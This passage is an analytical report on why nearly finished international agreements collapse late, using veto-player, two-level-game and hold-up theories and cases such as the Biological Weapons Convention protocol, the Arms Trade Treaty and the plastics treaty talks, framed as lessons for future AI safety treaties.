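# Why nearly finished technology agreements unravel, and what that means for AI treaties

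## The stages of a treaty and where it can still fail

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Governments often take years to write one, and a single state or a legislature can still stop it after negotiators have settled most of the text. In 2001 the United States stopped a protocol to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention this way. The convention bans the weapons but contains no means of checking compliance, so in 1995 its member states began negotiating a protocol with declarations and inspections. On 30 March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of about 210 pages, and the session that discussed it ended "with applause", as Rissanen wrote in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001). Less than three months later the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the same group that his government was "unable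 to support the current text, even with changes" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). No other country at the talks opposed the protocol, according to an official whom Whitehair and Brugger cite in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Most governments would not go on without the United States, and the delegations could not even agree on a report of their proceedings because they disagreed over whether to blame Washington in it.

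This report uses "late collapse" to mean the failure, open-ended delay or serious weakening of an agreement after governments have settled its main text but before it binds the states it needs. An international agreement on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would pass through the same stages as any other treaty. At each stage it would need the consent of particular people, bodies or states, which political scientists call veto players. The veto players change from stage to stage, and so does how much a refusal harms everyone else.

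### Writing and adopting the text

Negotiations start from a mandate, which is a decision to open talks on a given subject. A state that dislikes the idea can refuse at this stage, and if the body deciding works by consensus, that refusal prevents the talks from starting. Refusing now wastes the least work, since nobody has yet spent years on a draft. States can also judge the draft against the mandate at the end of the talks. Mahley's main argument in 2001 was that the draft could not achieve the group's original aim of strengthening confidence that states were complying.

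Delegations then build a draft out of their own proposals and put disputed wording in square brackets. The draft behind Tóth's text ran to 343 pages, many of them full of brackets. A delegation can quietly refuse to agree at this stage by keeping its brackets, which passes the dispute to whoever handles the text next. In 1972 the UN Commission on International Trade Law could not agree on parts of a convention about time limits for claims in international sales, so members bracketed those parts and left them to a later diplomatic conference, according to a note by the commission's secretariat on how it takes decisions (UNCITRAL, 2007). Some delegates in the General Assembly thought it premature to call a conference on a text in that state, but the Assembly called one.

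If states cannot agree on the bracketed passages, the chair may write a compromise text that trades one side's demands against another's. This makes refusing harder, because a state that reopens one passage invites the others to reopen theirs, and a state that cannot accept the package has to reject all of it in public. The text also looks more settled than it is, because the chair has removed the brackets before the delegations have shown that they accept the result.

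Adoption is the negotiating body's formal acceptance of a final text. It fixes the wording but does not bind any state. The default rules come from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). Under Article 9, all the states that drew up the text must consent to its adoption. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

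Many UN bodies prefer consensus, under which a text passes only if no state formally objects. This is weaker than unanimity, because a delegation can dislike the text, put its reservations on the record and still let the chair declare consensus. In the trade law commission, France did not oppose sending a draft convention on international bills of exchange to the General Assembly, but stated that the draft's shortcomings would discourage states from joining. A text can therefore pass by consensus even though few states may be willing to ratify it.

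The effect of an objection depends on what the rules allow when consensus fails. In most UN bodies, a delegation that blocks consensus in effect forces a vote, which it may well lose. If the rules allow only consensus, any one participant can "hold the others to ransom", a phrase UNCITRAL repeats.

### From signature to binding law

After adoption, the text opens for signature. For most treaties among many states, signing only announces that the government intends to seek approval at home. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) calls this simple signature. Some treaties, mostly between two states, let a government bind itself by signing. A government that refuses to sign does not prevent others from signing, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention the treaty creates no obligations for it without its consent.

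Signing does bring one duty. Under Article 18, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". It need not carry out the treaty's terms, so a signatory to a disarmament treaty does not have to start dismantling weapons. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, so a new government can end it with an announcement. States that have already ratified have the same duty while they wait for the treaty to come into force, but only if that is not "unduly delayed", and Article 18 sets no specific time limit. The duty is weak protection against late collapse because it restrains only governments that are still undecided about leaving.

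Ratification is the act by which a state formally consents, towards other states, to be bound by a treaty. Confusingly, people also use the word for a parliament's approval at home, which has no effect abroad until the government deposits a signed instrument with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. The legislature can block ratification by voting no, and the executive can block it by not submitting the treaty to the legislature or by not depositing the instrument after the vote. Since there is generally no deadline for ratifying, the executive never has to admit that it is refusing.

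Domestic opponents have good reason to act at this point. Article 27 bars a state from citing its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty in force, so a legal objection at home is far more useful before ratification than after it. The prospect of a domestic refusal can also affect the negotiations. An American president needs the Senate's consent to ratify, and Mahley told the other delegations that parts of the draft protocol ignored conditions his government had long said it needed to get that consent.

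A treaty binds no one until enough states have ratified it for it to enter into force. Each treaty has its own threshold, which determines who can delay it. Except for the default rule, the examples below come from the United Nations handbook.

| Who must ratify | Example | Who can keep the treaty out of force |
|---|---|---|
| All negotiating states (the default if the text has no rule) | Article 24 of the Vienna Convention | Any one of them |
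| Every state on a list | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Any state on the list |
| A number of states with a set share of the trade or votes | International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006: 12 producers with 60% of the listed votes, 10 consumers with 60% of imports | A few large producers or importers together |
| A plain number of states | Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, 1998: 60 states | No single state |

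Requiring a set number of ratifications, from any countries, best prevents one government from blocking a treaty, but it also lets the treaty start without the countries whose conduct it was meant to change. Listing countries that must ratify ensures that they have joined before the treaty starts, but gives each of them a veto. The timber agreement is a compromise between the two approaches. It also had a lower threshold for entering into force provisionally if the main one was not met.

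Before a treaty enters into force, the loss of one ratification can keep it from ever binding anyone. Once it is in force, under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it does not lapse merely because the number of parties falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless its own terms provide for that.

### After entry into force

Once a treaty is in force, a single refusal usually does less damage. Under the default rule in Article 40, an amendment does not bind a party that declines it, so that party stays under the old version while those that accept follow the new one. Some treaties set different rules. Amendments to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, need acceptance by three-quarters of the parties and then apply to those that accepted. Under other treaties, an amendment takes effect after a set period unless a party objects, which is quick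 if none does but gives every party a veto.

Withdrawal is an even weaker way to stop others, because it releases only the state that leaves. A party may leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state that wants to leave must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

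Governments can avoid most of these stages by issuing a political declaration. Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether governments intend it to create legal obligations, not on its title, so an exchange of letters or a memorandum of understanding can be a treaty. The UN Secretariat once declined to register a framework for an association of parliamentarians as a treaty because it created no rights and duties enforceable under international law. A declaration needs no ratification and has no entry-into-force threshold, so governments have fewer chances to refuse it. But it also carries no Article 18 duty and no notice period, so a government can drop it on the day it changes its mind, though it may face political consequences.

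### What counts as a late collapse

Many negotiations fail without coming close to a treaty. *International Nonregimes* (Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, 2007) lists deforestation and coral reefs among the policy areas that have no treaty. At the time, governments had been discussing deforestation since 1990 without agreeing on a binding convention, and they had never opened formal talks on coral reefs. Neither is a late collapse, because neither had a settled text. A state's withdrawal from a treaty it has already joined is not a late collapse either, because the remaining parties still have a treaty.

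Deadlock and late collapse can be hard to tell apart. Mahley maintained that the United States had voiced the same concerns since the first sessions in 1995. If he was right, the applause in May 2001 was for the chairman's drafting, and the underlying disagreement had hardly changed. Still, a complete text existed and only one delegation at the talks refused it, which was never true of the negotiations on deforestation.

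A late refusal can have five outcomes, three of which are abandonment, delay and dilution. States abandoned the biological weapons protocol. They have both delayed and diluted a carbon price on shipping. Governments approved it in April 2025 but still had not adopted it in December 2026, as Gao reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026). The outline now under discussion is weaker than the approved version, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

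Negotiating states may also continue without the objector. In March 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the conference called to adopt it. Its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions (*What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?*). The vote did not bind the three objectors to the treaty, so whether it rescued the treaty depends on how well the treaty works without them.

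The remaining outcome is that states repair the treaty with a later agreement. They cannot use the treaty's own amendment procedure before the treaty is in force, but they can write a second agreement that changes the first. They did this in 1994 with the deep-seabed mining rules of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and arranged to apply the new agreement provisionally from 16 November 1994 if it had not entered into force by then.

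### Why a list of failures cannot show a cause

Studying only the treaties that collapsed late can mislead us about why they collapsed. Suppose that industry lobbied against nine of ten such treaties. If it also lobbied against nine of ten treaties that survived, these figures would give no reason to blame lobbying for the collapses. The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed that choosing cases by their outcome can distort real research. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, she retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time.

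Research on treaties has mostly had the opposite problem. Dimitrov and colleagues complain that it studies successes and so has "no control groups". Scholars give networks of experts much of the credit for environmental treaties, but Dimitrov and colleagues point out that such networks were just as active on coral reefs, where no treaty followed, so the networks' presence alone cannot explain success. They propose comparing cases with different outcomes, but their own categories are too coarse to capture late collapse. They count an ineffective treaty as a treaty, so an agreement that governments gutted in the last month of talks would count as a success.

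The surviving treaties also need to be chosen carefully, because a treaty that nobody tried to stop shows little about which rules protect against that. The useful comparisons are with agreements that survived a serious late refusal, as the Arms Trade Treaty did. There are few of these, and they differ from the failures in subject, decade and the power of the state that refused. Finding a rule only among the survivors is a reason to trace what it did in each case, but until someone does, it is weak evidence that the rule protected them.

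## Why objections come late

Governments that dislike a planned treaty often wait until the end to object, even though they could do so at the start. The theories that best explain this come from research on summit meetings, national lawmaking, trade talks and land sales, so they need some adapting to fit treaties.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes diplomacy as a two-level game in which governments bargain with one another and each must also win support for the result at home. He uses "ratification" loosely, for any decision at home that the agreement needs. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund to cut spending and the unions then refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed in his sense, even though no parliament has voted. All the countries must ratify the same text, so people at home can only accept or reject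 it. An amendment amounts to a rejection unless every other party accepts it.

Putnam's central concept is the win-set, the set of agreements that would win a yes-or-no vote. Any veto player's win-set is the versions it would accept over the status quo, and negotiators can reach a deal only if the win-sets overlap. People who do well without an agreement will accept few versions of one. Putnam expects small-town barbers to be more isolationist than international bankers, for instance, because failed talks hurt them less. He also argues that the win-set often shrinks when an issue becomes politically prominent, because new groups get involved who do not much mind if the talks fail. A complete text probably attracts more attention than a draft full of bracketed, unagreed wording, so a government may lose support at home just as the text is ready.

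An agreement can then fail in two ways. In a voluntary defection, a government abandons an agreement it could have kept. In an involuntary defection, the government wants to keep its promise but a veto player at home blocks it. This happened after the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s. American negotiators had agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that raised duties on some imports, but Congress did not approve the change. Other governments would want to know which kind of defection they face. They can pressure an unwilling government, but it may be better to help one that is unable to keep its promise, for example with a concession that wins over a few undecided legislators.

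Outsiders have trouble telling the two apart, because a government can blame its legislature for its own choice. It also has reason to exaggerate the opposition at home during the talks, since a negotiator with a small win-set can demand more. The American secretary of state told Panama several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept a new canal treaty. But if a negotiator narrows the win-set too far, it no longer overlaps with the other side's. And if every delegation complains about a difficult parliament, negotiators may ignore a real warning.

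Putnam points out in a footnote that if negotiators knew each other's win-sets with certainty, they would never send home a text that was going to fail. So when ratification fails, either someone misjudged a win-set, the win-set changed after the negotiators settled the text, or someone voted no as a tactic. A legislator who believes the other side would accept less has a reason to reject the first text and wait for a second. Putnam suggests this may explain Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's position on the Versailles Treaty in 1919. He leaves such votes out of his theory, but American senators also bargained with their votes over the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s.

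### How far apart the veto players are

The term "veto player" comes from research on national politics. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) applies it to presidents, second chambers and coalition parties. He argues that large changes become impossible when there are many veto players, they want very different things and each is united internally. His evidence comes from national governments and the European Union, but his reasoning is easy to apply to a treaty.

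Suppose that a treaty has to settle a single number, say how strict its inspections are. The status quo is 0. Three governments have ideal points of 4, 6 and 10, which means that each would choose that number if it could decide alone. Each accepts any text that is closer to its ideal point than the status quo is:

| Ideal point | Texts the government accepts |
|---|---|
| 4 | Between 0 and 8 |
| 6 | Between 0 and 12 |
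| 10 | Between 0 and 20 |

All three governments accept any text between 0 and 8, so a text at 6 passes. Then an election replaces the first government with one whose ideal point is 2. The new government wants a treaty but accepts only texts between 0 and 4, so the same text fails. A text at 3 would still pass, so the other two can save the agreement if they are willing to weaken it by half.

In this example the least ambitious government sets the limit. A fourth government with an ideal point of 7 would make no difference, because it would accept everything that the governments at 4 and 10 both accept. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule and warns that, because of it, simply counting veto players can mislead. A treaty among thirty like-minded states may be safer than one among three states that disagree.

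Tsebelis's theory also shows how much a skilful chair can do. Whoever writes the take-it-or-leave-it text, whom he calls the agenda setter, can pick any version that all the veto players would accept. In the example, the chair could choose anything up to 8 before the election but only up to 4 after it. If no version is acceptable to everyone, it makes no difference who drafts the text.

A cruder calculation leaves out what governments want and gives each one a probability of consenting. If each of n veto players consents with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all of them consent with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.60 for ten veto players and 0.36 for twenty. A treaty that needs twenty consents would therefore probably fail, even though each consent is very likely.

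The calculation assumes that governments decide independently, so that one government's refusal doesn't change the odds that others will refuse. This is rarely true. Allies follow each other, and governments with similar economies tend to like or dislike the same clauses. If all twenty always decided alike, the probability that all consent would be 0.95, the same as for a single state. But multiplying gives too high a probability that two states both agree when a concession that wins over one loses the consent of the other. The calculation also treats 0.95 as fixed, whereas a state may be more likely to refuse once it knows that the others cannot do without it.

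### The price of the last signature

Hold-up means demanding extra concessions late, when one's consent has become indispensable. Suppose five states would each gain 20 units from a treaty that all five must sign, and four have signed. If the fifth refuses, the other four lose 80 units between them, so it can demand up to 80 for its signature. If it got the full 80, it would have the entire benefit of the treaty, including its own gain of 20.

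The fifth state could demand at most 80. It would also lose 20 if the treaty failed, so walking away would hurt it too. If the total gain of 100 were split evenly between the fifth state and the other four as a group, the four would pay it 30, bringing its gain to 50. It could demand much less if the four could go ahead without it, as in economists' models of treaty participation.

Economists have mostly studied this "holdout problem" in land sales where a developer needs every plot on a site. In *The Hold-Out Problem*'s model of such sales, whoever makes the final offer takes the whole surplus, so owners may delay in the hope of being last. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, looked for the simplest conditions that produce the problem. In their model, the buyer bargains with one owner at a time, and each pair splits the gain from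 their deal evenly. Suppose two plots are each worth 10 to their owners, a project that needs both is worth 40, and a single plot is worth nothing to the buyer. The buyer then pays the first owner 12.5 and the second 25. The second owner gets more because the buyer has already paid for the first plot, which is useless without the second.

If the project is worth only 25, the buyer never starts, even though the owners value their plots at a total of 20. But this result depends on the first sale being final. When Miceli and Segerson let the buyer cancel earlier purchases, both owners get the same price and the project goes ahead.

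Treaties already contain something like a right to cancel. States that ratify early have few obligations until the treaty enters into force, so if the last state asks too much, they can abandon the treaty without having carried out their side. But they cannot recover the political effort they spent at home, or easily take back concessions that everyone has seen in the text. Hold-up should therefore be possible in treaty talks, but weaker than in a land sale where every payment is final.

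Experiments give mixed support for the idea that bargaining last is an advantage. In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) had groups bargain over deals that needed everyone's agreement. Holding out was common and, on average, raised a player's earnings. Players were less aggressive when delay cost them money. When they had several rounds to bargain, nearly all the deals eventually went through. In another experiment, *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem*, the first seller to bargain had an advantage when contracts did not depend on the other sale. That is close to the setting in which Miceli and Segerson expect the last seller to do best, but the experiment had only two sellers and delay cost them nothing. Neither experiment involved governments. Hold-up is a plausible reason for delay and late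 concessions, but on this evidence it is a weaker explanation of why states abandon a treaty altogether, since someone holding out for better terms still wants a deal.

### Why lasting agreements are harder to finish

Many scholars have argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats can expect retaliation later. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) agrees that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes it harder for states to choose which agreement to enforce in the first place.

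A favourable clause benefits a government every year the agreement lasts. Suppose better wording is worth 1 a year to a government. If the government discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, the wording is worth about 10 in total; at 2 per cent, it is worth about 50. A patient government also loses little by conceding next year instead of today. So the longer an agreement will bind, and the more the governments care about the future, the more each of them gains by holding out for better terms.

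Fearon models this as a war of attrition. Two states both prefer either of two deals to no deal, but they disagree about which is better, and each waits for the other to give in. When they do not settle at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x − y is the difference between the two deals, r is the yearly discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement. In his example the difference is 1, each state loses 5 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The average wait is then one year, and the states have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within that time. With a discount rate of 2 per cent and everything else the same, the average wait is five years. These figures describe the slowest outcome that the model allows, and the states may settle sooner.

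The formula also shows why a state that loses little without a treaty is in a strong position. In a version of the model where neither state knows how much the other loses, the state that loses less proves it by holding out longer, and it is more likely to get its preferred deal.

None of this applies if the states expect the agreement to be unenforceable. They have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms, and they may happily endorse something vague. Praise for a treaty without working verification is therefore poor evidence of support. If negotiators later add inspections that would work, governments that seemed content may object because the wording now matters.

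Trade talks fit Fearon's argument fairly well. In the Kennedy Round, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. The deadlines they had set themselves had been largely useless. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies, and even the expiry of American negotiating authority did not force a deal. Congress could extend the authority, and in 1991 it did. A deadline produces last-minute concessions only if the parties believe it is final.

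Fearon discusses weaknesses in his theory. He allows only two possible deals, while real negotiators can usually split the difference, and models that allow many deals make no clear prediction about delay. He also could not measure how patient governments are, so he compared kinds of agreement by how long they were likely to last. Border disputes, where a settlement is meant to be permanent, often continue for decades, while governments frequently agree on short-term action to steady a currency. But voters also care about borders in a way they do not care about currency interventions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

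### Five reasons for a late refusal

A government can refuse late for several reasons. It may discover a problem late, since a ministry or an industry cannot work out what inspections will cost until the text specifies who inspects what. It may have had doubts for years but gained nothing by voicing them, because the talks might fail anyway, another state might object first and take the blame, and no obligation begins until it ratifies. It may also be waiting until its signature is worth most. Finally, a new government may reject an agreement negotiated under its predecessor, as a new American administration did with the Kyoto Protocol.

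The remaining possibility is that the objecting state never meant to join. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, was more interested in winning over public opinion with arms control talks than in reaching agreements, according to the histories that Fearon draws on. He supported the 1955 "Open Skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection to deflect pressure for arms control while the United States stayed ahead in the arms race.

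From the outside these refusals can look identical, but they should leave different evidence.

| Reason for lateness | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Costs became concrete only in the final text | Objections concern clauses that appeared late, often from groups that had shown no interest before | Early records contain the same objections |
| Waiting was cheap | Internal papers show early doubts that the government kept to itself, and delay cost it little | The government fought openly to change early drafts |
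| Leverage had peaked | The government names a price and signs when it gets it | It turns down every offer |
| The government changed | The old government was preparing to ratify, and the new one reversed course | The old government had the same objections or was already stalling |
| Early support was insincere | Internal papers show that it never intended to join, and each concession meets a new objection | It had already passed laws or set aside money to carry out the treaty |

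A state can have more than one reason for objecting late. A new government, for example, may dislike the text and also notice that everyone is waiting for its signature. The best test for hold-up is to offer a concession, because a state that is holding out for more should eventually accept, while one that never wanted the treaty will raise another objection. Insincerity is the hardest reason to establish, since the best evidence is in archives that may stay closed for decades.

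The American refusal of the biological weapons protocol in 2001 shows how much public evidence can establish about a late objection. Mahley asked for nothing in exchange for American support, which counts against hold-up. If he was right that the objections dated from 1995, the United States did not first discover the problem in the final text, and it had not kept quiet about it. Although the refusal came six months after a new president took office, the change of government explains less than the timing suggests if the previous administration shared the objections. But a government that has decided to leave has good reason to describe its objections as old, so his statement cannot settle the matter without the records of the earlier sessions.

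### Whether the theory can fail a test

The main objection to explanations of this kind is that they fit any failure after the fact. When a treaty fails, the analyst concludes that whoever refused was a veto player and that the text was outside its win-set. If the treaty had passed, the same analyst would have said that the text was inside everyone's win-set, so the explanation doesn't account for either outcome.

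We can identify most veto players in advance from constitutions, voting rules and entry-into-force thresholds, and then predict where failures should cluster. Tsebelis did this for laws on working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies. Countries with many veto players, especially ones whose positions were far apart, passed fewer significant laws, although they passed more laws overall. For treaties, the equivalent prediction is that late collapse is more common when a treaty needs every state on a list to ratify it, when those states want very different things, or when one of them is comfortable without a treaty. If late collapse were just as common in other cases, that would be evidence against the theory.

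This reply defends the theory well for groups of treaties, but much less well for any single case. Tsebelis holds that many distant veto players are enough to prevent large changes, but that having few does not guarantee change, so a treaty that collapses with only one veto player does not count against his theory. It is also hard to measure how far apart governments are before one of them refuses, because they have reasons to hide their win-sets and, as Putnam notes, are often badly wrong about each other's domestic politics.

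Governments may also avoid starting treaties that they expect to fail. Fearon argues that enforcement looks unimportant if we study only serious negotiations, because states rarely negotiate seriously when they think cheating would ruin the result. Similarly, having many veto players could look harmless among treaties that reach a final text if governments only attempt such treaties when the veto players already mostly agree. A fair test would have to include negotiations that governments considered but never opened, and record each veto player's position before the outcome was known.

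## When one state can block consensus

When the rules require consensus, any participating state can block an agreement, even a state that neither makes nor buys the technology under discussion. A state that objects does not have to give a good reason or propose a better alternative.

The consensus rule often covers the agenda and the list of speakers as well as the treaty itself, so a government that does not want to reject a popular treaty openly can hold up the talks over procedure instead.

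Most delegations with doubts still stay silent. Blocking alone annoys every other delegation, and a small state may need their votes or aid a month later. Objections are therefore likely to come from governments that are powerful enough to ignore the annoyance or already isolated, or from groups whose members can share the blame. The negotiations on arms exports, plastics and autonomous weapons have had objectors of each kind.

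### Why governments accept the rule

Powerful states often demand consensus as a condition of taking part. In 2006 the United States cast the only vote against a General Assembly resolution to start work on an arms trade treaty. The Obama administration reversed that position in October 2009, provided that the negotiating conference decided by consensus. The treaty's sponsors agreed because the United States was the world's largest arms exporter, and a treaty without it seemed to have little point. The talks on the biological weapons protocol also ran by consensus.

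Governments defend the rule on principle too. At an informal meeting on the plastics treaty in June 2026, the head of India's delegation, Adarsh Swaika, said that consensus ensures "complete collective ownership", according to *India Seeks Plastic Pollution Consensus, Safeguards Development Rights* (2026). India also opposed any cap on plastic production at that meeting, and consensus would let it block one, so its support for the rule may be both principled and self-interested.

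The best argument for consensus is that a treaty without the main producers may achieve little. If countries making half the world's plastic agree to cut their output by 20 per cent, world output falls by 10 per cent at most, and by less if factories elsewhere expand to serve the same customers. Weapons treaties have a similar problem, because a state that gives up a weapon may have a neighbour that keeps it.

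But a government can insist on weaker wording, let the weakened text pass and then never ratify it. The others are left with a weaker treaty than they wanted, and that government still hasn't joined. The consensus rule also favours a government that is comfortable with the status quo, because it gets its way if the talks drag on. In Fearon's war of attrition, that government is the side that can hold out longer.

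### How the Arms Trade Treaty got past a block

The Arms Trade Treaty sets common rules for exporting conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. Governments met in New York in July 2012 to finish it. On the last day the American delegation said it needed more time, Russia and several other states said the same, and the conference ended without a treaty. An American presidential election was three months away, and 51 senators had just warned President Obama in a letter that they would oppose a treaty restricting gun rights.

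The request for time seems to have been genuine. The day after the election, the United States voted with the majority in a General Assembly committee to hold another conference, and in March 2013 it accepted the text. The delay did not weaken the treaty either. The July draft banned exports made "for the purpose of" facilitating genocide and other atrocities, a purpose that a seller could nearly always deny. The March text banned an export if the approving government knew the weapons would be used for such atrocities.

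The second conference also worked by consensus, and on its last day, 28 March, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Iran and North Korea were under UN arms embargoes, and the treaty would ban exports that broke such embargoes. Syria, which was fighting a civil war, complained that the text did not ban arms supplies to rebel groups. None of the three had much goodwill to lose by objecting. Mexico proposed that the chair declare consensus anyway, because the rules did not define the word. Russia objected, and the chair did not attempt it.

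The General Assembly had kept the subject on its own agenda, so the treaty's supporters were able to take the text there. On 2 April, five days after the block, the Assembly adopted it unchanged, with only the same three states voting against.

Changing forum got the treaty adopted, and it entered into force in December 2014, after 50 states had ratified it. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a state that does not support a treaty at adoption may still join later. Russia and India also abstained and have not joined, nor have the three objectors. The United States had made the consensus rule a condition of taking part, but the rule did not secure its membership. It voted for the treaty and signed it, but never ratified it, and in 2019 it announced that it would not.

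The vote also could not undo concessions that negotiators had already made to reach consensus. For instance, the treaty requires exporters to assess the risks of ammunition sales but not to report those sales, a limit the United States had insisted on. The vote may also make later talks harder. Governments now know that a majority may take a text out of a consensus body and vote on it elsewhere, which gives reluctant governments a reason to object before the text is complete.

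### Plastics and the missing voting rule

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly set up a committee to write a binding treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. Draft rule 38.1 would have let the committee decide by a two-thirds majority once every effort at consensus had failed, but the committee never adopted it. *Summary of the First Session of the Fifth Session* (Kantai, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes how a preparatory meeting in Dakar could not agree on voting rights for regional blocs. The committee then applied most of its rules provisionally and recorded that its members disagreed about rule 38.1. Yet at the same session it held two votes to elect officers.

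The session that was supposed to finish the treaty opened in Busan, South Korea, on 25 November 2024. On the first day, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia (for the Arab Group) and several others insisted that the committee decide all matters of substance by consensus and that nobody invoke rule 38.1. The other delegations agreed, giving up the threat of a vote before the week's bargaining over the text began.

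Delegates made some progress on product design and waste management but could not agree on production. Some governments wanted to limit how much new plastic the world makes, while others wanted the treaty to deal only with waste. Russia accepted the chair's paper as a starting point on several conditions, including that delegates could still choose to have no article on supply. The chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, issued a new text on the last Sunday, and early the next morning delegates suspended the session.

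Governments tried again in Geneva from 5 to 15 August 2025, with 183 states present, and failed again. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, it was unclear when the meeting closed which document the next one would work from. Although there was a long draft, governments had never settled the question of production, so Busan and Geneva were closer to deadlocks than to late collapses in the strict sense.

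Many accounts blame the oil producers. Down To Earth's *Consensus fails to unlock global plastic treaty negotiations in Geneva* describes a small group of petrostates and large plastic producers that in effect paralysed the talks. *Plastics treaty talks stall again* (Seema, 2025), written for the campaign group Trash Hero, argues that these states used the consensus rule to block limits on production, but also calls the collapse "far better than the alternative". Agence Europe's *Resumption of negotiations for a 'plastic pollution treaty' ended in another failure* reports that the chair's last draft did not satisfy the nearly 100 states that had called for an ambitious treaty two months earlier. In Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns*, Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, says that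 countries "across the ambition spectrum" rejected it. Because the oil producers refused a treaty that limited production and the governments that wanted limits refused one without them, their win-sets did not overlap, and a different chair could not have fixed that.

After Geneva, many governments proposed switching to majority voting, according to The Nation Thailand's *Global plastics pact stalls, petroleum producers reject plastic reduction* (2025). They might not have won. A two-thirds majority of all 183 states is 122, and only about 100 want to address the growth of production. UN bodies usually leave abstentions out of the count, so 100 votes in favour would be enough if at least 33 of the other 83 states abstained or stayed away, leaving no more than 50 against.

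Oil and petrochemical interests clearly matter here, but how they matter is less clear. Manufacturers make most plastic from oil and gas, and the United States and Saudi Arabia both oppose any limit on production, as KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports. Lobbyists for the fossil fuel and chemical industries attended the Geneva session, but this does not show that they changed any government's position, since a state that depends on oil revenue has its own reasons to resist. Oil revenue explains India's objection less well, because India imports most of its oil and bases its objection on the right to development.

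### Diluting a text until nobody objects

A new chair, Julio Cordano, spent 2026 meeting heads of delegation informally, partly behind closed doors. He wrote an "aid to negotiations", a paper setting out possible treaty articles based on what governments told him. The first version came out in August, and a scientist who spoke to the news agency AFP thought it pointed towards a less ambitious treaty (Premium Beauty News' *Plastic pollution*).

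The revised version, which Cordano released in late November, adds an article on the treaty's scope. Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*, an angry press release from an American environmental group, quotes the article. It would exclude "hydrocarbons and their derivatives" from the treaty, along with "[levels of] production" of new plastic and possibly of monomers, the small molecules that factories link together to make plastic. Governments have yet to settle the bracketed words. If they keep "levels of", the treaty could not cap how much plastic a country makes, but it might still regulate how factories make it. If they delete the words, the treaty could not regulate production at all. Either way, governments that want a cap would have to remove that part of the article. They can still do so, since KSL describes the passage as wording for delegates to use if they decide on an exclusion.

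The hydrocarbon clause could be read to cover plastic products as well as production. Cordano says that plastic products are not hydrocarbon derivatives "in this concept", but a government that wanted to avoid an obligation could argue that they are, because most plastic derives from oil and gas. If governments keep the clause, they should write his reading into the treaty.

Elsewhere the paper keeps a topic but makes the duty optional. States would limit releases of microplastics only "as appropriate". A measure on products with added microplastics, itself in brackets, would apply only where each country decides that a product poses a risk. The paper mentions waste pickers, but governments have yet to choose between "shall" and "should" for the duty to support workers through the change. It replaces common standards for product design with guidance that the parties would write later.

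Cordano says in his defence that he needs a treaty "everybody can accept". Under a consensus rule he is right, and Tsebelis's theory would predict much the same behaviour from any chair who wanted a deal. But concessions to the oil producers may lose the other side's support. The European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. In October, Cordano still thought a deal was possible, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

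### Autonomous weapons, one word at a time

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular weapons through five separate protocols. Since 2014 its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The group of experts on these weapons received its first three-year mandate and had to report to a review conference at the end of 2026 (Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). In March 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that if states waited, "We will be overtaken by technological developments" (Al-Monitor (2026)).

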